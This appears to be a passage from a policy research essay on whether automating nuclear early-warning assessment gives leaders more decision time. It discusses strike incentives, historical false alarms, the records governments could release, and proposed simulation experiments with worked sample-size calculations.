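The United States has also worried recently about satellite images exposing its own forces. In September 2026, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) reported that Russian images were helping Iran target American facilities. In November, the American government asked private satellite companies to limit images of the Middle East that Iran could use to target American troops, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

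Warning requires much less information than a disarming strike, however. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and a rival has a 10 percent chance of seeing each one leave its base. If the chances are independent, the rival will see at least one of them leave 99.5 percent of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995

To destroy the whole force, the rival would have to know where every launcher was. Even with a 95 percent chance of locating each one, it would find all 50 only about 8 percent of the time:

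0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

A state could build a warning system that watched bases and ports but did not try to track launchers or submarines after they left. Such a system would provide useful warning but be nearly useless for a disarming strike. However, a rival would see the satellites but not the software's instructions. If it feared that the system was tracking its forces, it might keep its missiles ready to fire at shorter notice or disperse its launchers earlier in a crisis, which would look like preparation for an attack.

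### The temptation to strike first

A leader who responds to a correct tactical warning is retaliating against an attack already under way. Strategic warning comes earlier, while the opponent can still decide not to attack. A leader who fully believes it may attack first and start a war that might otherwise have been avoided.

Soviet military planners considered a pre-emptive nuclear strike a real possibility. The advisory board wrote that, in Soviet military writings, the side that launched a massed nuclear strike first had an overwhelming advantage. In Soviet exercises, a war in Europe usually became nuclear when Soviet forces struck just before NATO could. In 1981, Warsaw Pact leaders signed a secret agreement that included a scenario for pre-empting an American surprise attack.

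A state with secure submarines has much less reason to strike first. It can use early warning to protect more of its forces, though its opponent may see those precautions as preparations for an attack. A state that has vulnerable missiles and can find its opponent's has the strongest motive to strike first, and better tracking software could strengthen that motive.

False strategic warnings are also harder to end. When satellites wrongly report a missile launch, the alarm ends within about half an hour, because nothing lands. But if software wrongly reports that an opponent is preparing to attack, a week without an attack may mean only that the opponent has postponed it. Soviet intelligence spent years looking for signs of a Western first strike under its RYAN program, which it did not end until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

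## How could the dispute be tested?

Arguments about automated assessment could become as hard to disprove as a false strategic warning unless each side says in advance what evidence would count against its arguments.

People who expect software to give leaders more time predict that leaders in exercises will deliberate longer after automation than before, while launch deadlines and alert levels stay the same. Those who expect other changes to use up the added time predict that planners will bring deadlines forward, more forces will stand ready to fire, rivals will deploy faster or closer missiles, or leaders will ask fewer questions about a warning. Because the time could be used up in so many ways, the second group also needs to say how large a change would count and how soon it should come. Otherwise they could treat any new missile in the next 20 years as confirmation.

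The truth could lie between the two predictions, and a simple ratio would show where:

Share absorbed = 1 − (gain in decision time / time saved in assessment)

If software saves three minutes and the leader gains one, two-thirds of the saving has been lost. If the leader ends up with less time than before, the share lost is more than 1. Only losses that automation caused should count.

Average deliberation times can mislead. Suppose an official playing the president spends two minutes on each of nine easy alarms and ten minutes on a hard one, an average of 2.8 minutes. If software dismisses the nine easy alarms before they reach the official, the average rises to ten minutes, even though the official has no more time for the hard one.

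### Exercises and past alarms

Command exercises could provide the most direct evidence. Staff would log when officers began assessing the warning, when they reached a verdict, when they briefed the leader and when the leader decided. If the assessment got three minutes shorter but the briefing began at the same time as before, the leader would have gained no time to decide. The main difficulties are that presidents may seldom take part, and that an exercise script can dictate when they decide.

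Real warning conferences are much more common. Hart and Goldwater counted 2,159 routine ones in the first half of 1980, plus 69 about possible threats. A conference ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat, so each has a clear finishing time. Suppose conferences about possible threats last five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of five minutes (both figures are invented). There were 78 of these conferences in 1979. If researchers compared 78 from before automation with 78 from after, they would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of about two and a quarter minutes in the average length.

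Such records could show whether software speeds up assessment, but not whether leaders think for longer. As of October 1980, no warning had led to a missile attack conference, the type that includes the president.

Comparisons over time would also need care. Routine conferences were almost three times as frequent in early 1980 as in 1979, and some of them concerned only changes to the sensors. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false information from its own computers and communications equipment, though its spokesmen thought such errors might occur two or three times a year. There is therefore no baseline for the faults that caused the most frightening alarms.

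Researchers should also record what officers do before a conference starts. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, gives clock times for the alarm of 3 June 1980. Strategic Air Command sounded the alert for its bomber crews two minutes after a screen showed threatening missiles. The Pentagon convened a conference 12 minutes after that alert.

### What governments could release

| Evidence | Public | Secret | Possible release |
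|---|---|---|---|
| Command exercises | A few old records, including some from Carter's 1977 exercise | Recent timings and scripts | Time taken by each step, without the scenario |
| Warning conferences | American counts from around 1980 and papers on a few alarms | Recent durations and details | Yearly counts and typical durations |
| Launch posture | Doctrine, and silos and bases visible to satellites | Current deadlines and procedures | Whether deadlines changed after automation |
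| Rivals' reactions | Many missile tests and deployments | The reasons for them | Old intelligence assessments and leaders' papers |

Governments have released similar records before, but slowly and unevenly. In 2012 the National Security Archive complained on its blog, Unredacted, that the Defense Department was still withholding details of false alarms from 31 years earlier, while the State Department had been much more open. That year it also reported a previously unknown false alarm, on 28 May 1980, which it had found in a memo from Defense Secretary Brown. The public list of alarms may therefore be incomplete.

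Some released papers already contain useful times. Odom's memo on the Soviet launches of March 1980 records that the conference began at 9:32 p.m. Carter Library papers published by the National Security Archive in 2022 describe the types of emergency conference.

Congressional auditors could examine the secret timings from before and after automation and publish only how much the time for each step had changed. Hart and Goldwater similarly wrote both a classified and a public version of their report.

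### Changes in posture and other uses of faster analysis

Researchers could look for changes in posture when new sensors enter service, provided they record the old posture first. The American polar warning satellites are due in 2028, so an auditor could start now. A study should track how much evidence the procedures require before a launch, as well as alert levels. Blair thought that putting launch under attack into the war plan had weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that a nuclear attack was in progress or had already happened.

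In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that states confident of being able to retaliate may automate less of their early warning. To test this, researchers would again need a baseline, in this case a rating of each state's confidence before it automated. If they inferred low confidence from the decision to automate, every state that automated would fit the theory by definition.

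Diplomatic records may reveal a rival's concerns sooner than military ones do. Five days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote privately to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive could not establish whether Soviet intelligence had noticed the alarm before American newspapers reported it. A study of how rivals reacted would also have to find out what they knew.

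Conventional targeting is the closest military case that already uses faster analysis, and it somewhat supports the absorption argument. Kahn and colleagues describe how the Maven Smart System, American targeting software, helped 20 people perform as well as a cell of more than 2,000 had during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and American forces struck thousands of targets in a short period. The commanders seem to have used much of the saved time to attack more targets. However, they had a long list of targets, while a president with a missile warning has one decision to make. It would be more useful to compare how long commanders considered each target before and after they had the software.

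Industrial control rooms could also provide evidence, because their operators have to judge alarms quickly too. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people in a simulated formaldehyde plant, in four groups of 23 with different levels of support. One group worked without help, another had a system that filtered out unimportant alarms, and the group with the most support also had an AI adviser. A warning centre could copy this design to separate the effect of fewer alarms from the effect of machine advice, but it would need larger groups. With 23 people in each, a 9 percent rate of mistakes would have to rise to about 42 percent before researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

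### A possible experiment

An experiment could test how a leader uses the saved minutes. Participants would play a president in a simulation like the Nuclear Biscuit, which has a 15-minute clock. The clock would start when the software began its assessment. Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | Deadline | Software's verdict | Minutes left after the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
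| Slower software | Minute 15 | Minute 5 | 10 |
| Time freed | Minute 15 | Minute 2 | 13 |
| Time absorbed | Minute 12 | Minute 2 | 10 |
| Earlier deadline only | Minute 12 | Minute 5 | 7 |

The software would report an attack to every participant, and the report would be false for half of each group. Radar data would arrive at minute eight and show no missiles if the report was false. Participants could question advisers, ask to see the original sensor data, or decide at once.

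If the advocates are right, people in the "time freed" group should deliberate longer and accept fewer false warnings than those with slower software. If they decide just as quickly, or accept more false warnings, the extra minutes have not helped. More time might even increase deference to the software. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept an AI's recommendation. That could be good or bad depending on whether the AI was right, so the experiment proposed here would vary whether the software is right.

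The "time absorbed" group would show what happens if planners bring the deadline forward by the three minutes that the software saves. Its members would have 10 minutes after the verdict, just like the group with slower software. But the radar data would still arrive at minute eight, so they would have only four minutes with it instead of seven.

The speed of a verdict may also affect how people judge it. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people used a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before replying. Those who waited two seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, though they used it in much the same way. A president might similarly distrust a verdict that came too quickly. To separate this effect from that of extra time, researchers could tell some people in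 the slower groups that the software had finished at minute two and officers had held back its verdict until minute five.

The choices offered to participants must include "do not launch". According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose that option when it is offered, but most choose some form of retaliation when it is not. Researchers should also ask whether participants believe the attack is real, since someone can believe a false warning and still refuse to launch.

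Deliberation is harder to measure than time. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), 377 people each made 160 judgements with recommendations from an AI. They reached the 60-second limit in only 68 of 60,320 rounds, so another minute would probably have changed little. The simulation should therefore record the questions people ask, the evidence they open and whether they wait for the radar, as well as the time between verdict and decision.

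Asking people how confident they feel would not be a good substitute. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists relied more on an AI's advice under time pressure, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 on a five-point scale.

### How many people would it need?

Suppose 9 percent of people accept a false warning in one group and 15 percent in another. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist. The number needed in each group is:

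n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.1275) / 0.0036 ≈ 456

Here p₁ is 0.09 and p₂ is 0.15. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 percent and 80 percent targets. Each group needs 456 people who receive a false warning. If an equal number in each group receive a correct warning, the four groups need 3,648 people altogether.

The 9 percent starting rate is a guess, close to the cadets' adjusted rate in the aircraft experiment. If the rate was instead 18 percent, as it was for the comparable civilians, detecting a rise of six points would take about 720 people per group. Finding no significant difference would not prove that the groups were the same, because with 456 people in each and a rate of about 9 percent, the estimated difference would be uncertain by nearly four percentage points in either direction.

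Recruiting that many officers would be difficult. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 West Point cadets to take their survey, and 236 completed it. At that rate, researchers would have to invite about 8,200 people. They could instead run the full experiment with the public and a smaller version with officers and officials. The smaller version would show whether the experts behaved very differently from the public, but it would miss small effects.

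Another way to save on recruitment is to give each person several warnings. Ten judgements from one person tell researchers less than one judgement from each of ten people, because a trusting person tends to trust the machine every time. The number of judgements needed grows by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of warnings per person, and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are to each other. With ten false warnings each and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so about 128 people per group would be enough. But people who had already seen one false alarm would be looking for another, and a president is unlikely to have practiced on nine warnings beforehand, so each person's response to the first warning would be the best evidence.

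Researchers could begin more cheaply with the Nuclear Biscuit simulation. Princeton's science and security programme, SGS, describes one experiment and two controlled observations that used it. Weiner and Kütt scheduled the transcripts for release in December 2025. Counting the questions players ask in them would show how much players can deliberate in 15 minutes and how much this varies among them.

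### What no experiment can show

Because the researchers choose the 12-minute deadline, this experiment could show how an earlier deadline affects a leader but not whether a government would adopt one. A government can take years to make that decision, as the United States did after the first warning satellites entered service.

Gallagher, who designed the role-playing game *Nuclear Decisions*, told the University of Maryland School of Public Policy that people arrive at a crisis through a long series of decisions and counter-reactions, which also affect how they respond to it. Retired planners could play a longer game in which they chose sensors, missiles and launch procedures, with each turn representing a year. This might reveal reactions that nobody had thought of, but it could not show how likely those reactions are, because the players would not be defending real budgets or risking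 a real country.

No one can randomly assign countries to automate their warning systems, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Suppose five of them automate, and four of those five later move towards launch on warning, along with one of the other four. This would be weak evidence of absorption, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 17 percent of the time if automation had no effect. Even if all five moved and none of the other four did, the result would be hard to interpret, because a government that feared losing its silos might buy the software and adopt launch on warning for the same reason.
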